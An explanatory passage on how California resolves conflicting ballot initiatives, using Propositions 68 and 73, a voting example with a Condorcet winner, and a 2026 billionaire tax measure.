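This happened in June 1988 with two initiatives on campaign finance. As *California Common Cause v. Fair Political Practices Com* (1990) explains, Proposition 68 set up a taxpayer-supported fund for legislative candidates, while Proposition 73 banned public money in all political campaigns. Both passed, and Proposition 73 got more votes.

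The state's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC, had to decide which rules applied. It compared the measures provision by provision and found that most of Proposition 68 either conflicted with Proposition 73 or couldn't be separated from provisions that did. It decided that a few remaining provisions could take effect, but the sponsors of Proposition 68 challenged its interpretation.

In 1990, the California Supreme Court refused to merge the two measures. Under the rule it later restated in *Gerken v. Fair Political Practices Com* (1993), only the measure with more yes votes can take effect when two initiatives compete, so no part of Proposition 68 took effect. Merging the two would have created a third package that voters had never considered as a whole. Stein (1993) describes the difficulty for judges, who must respect the public's decision without putting unworkable laws into effect.

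Counting yes votes can pick the wrong measure, because it never asks voters to choose between the two. Suppose 100 voters consider incompatible measures X and Y:

| Vote | Voters |
|---|---|
| Yes to both, but prefer Y | 40 |
| Yes to X only | 15 |
| Yes to Y only | 12 |
| No to both | 33 |

X gets 55 yes votes and Y gets 52, so X becomes law. But at least 52 voters prefer Y to both X and the status quo, so Y is the Condorcet winner. The third question on a Swiss ballot asks voters which measure they want if both pass. If they had answered it honestly, Y would have won.

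California's rule also gives opponents a second way to defeat a measure, as in the earlier case of the proposed billionaire tax, which became Proposition 40. Before the election, Roe (2026) explained in *If California's Prop. 42 passes with more votes than Prop. 40* that a rival measure could block the tax by passing with just one more vote. Voters rejected Proposition 40 (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*), so the conflict never arose.
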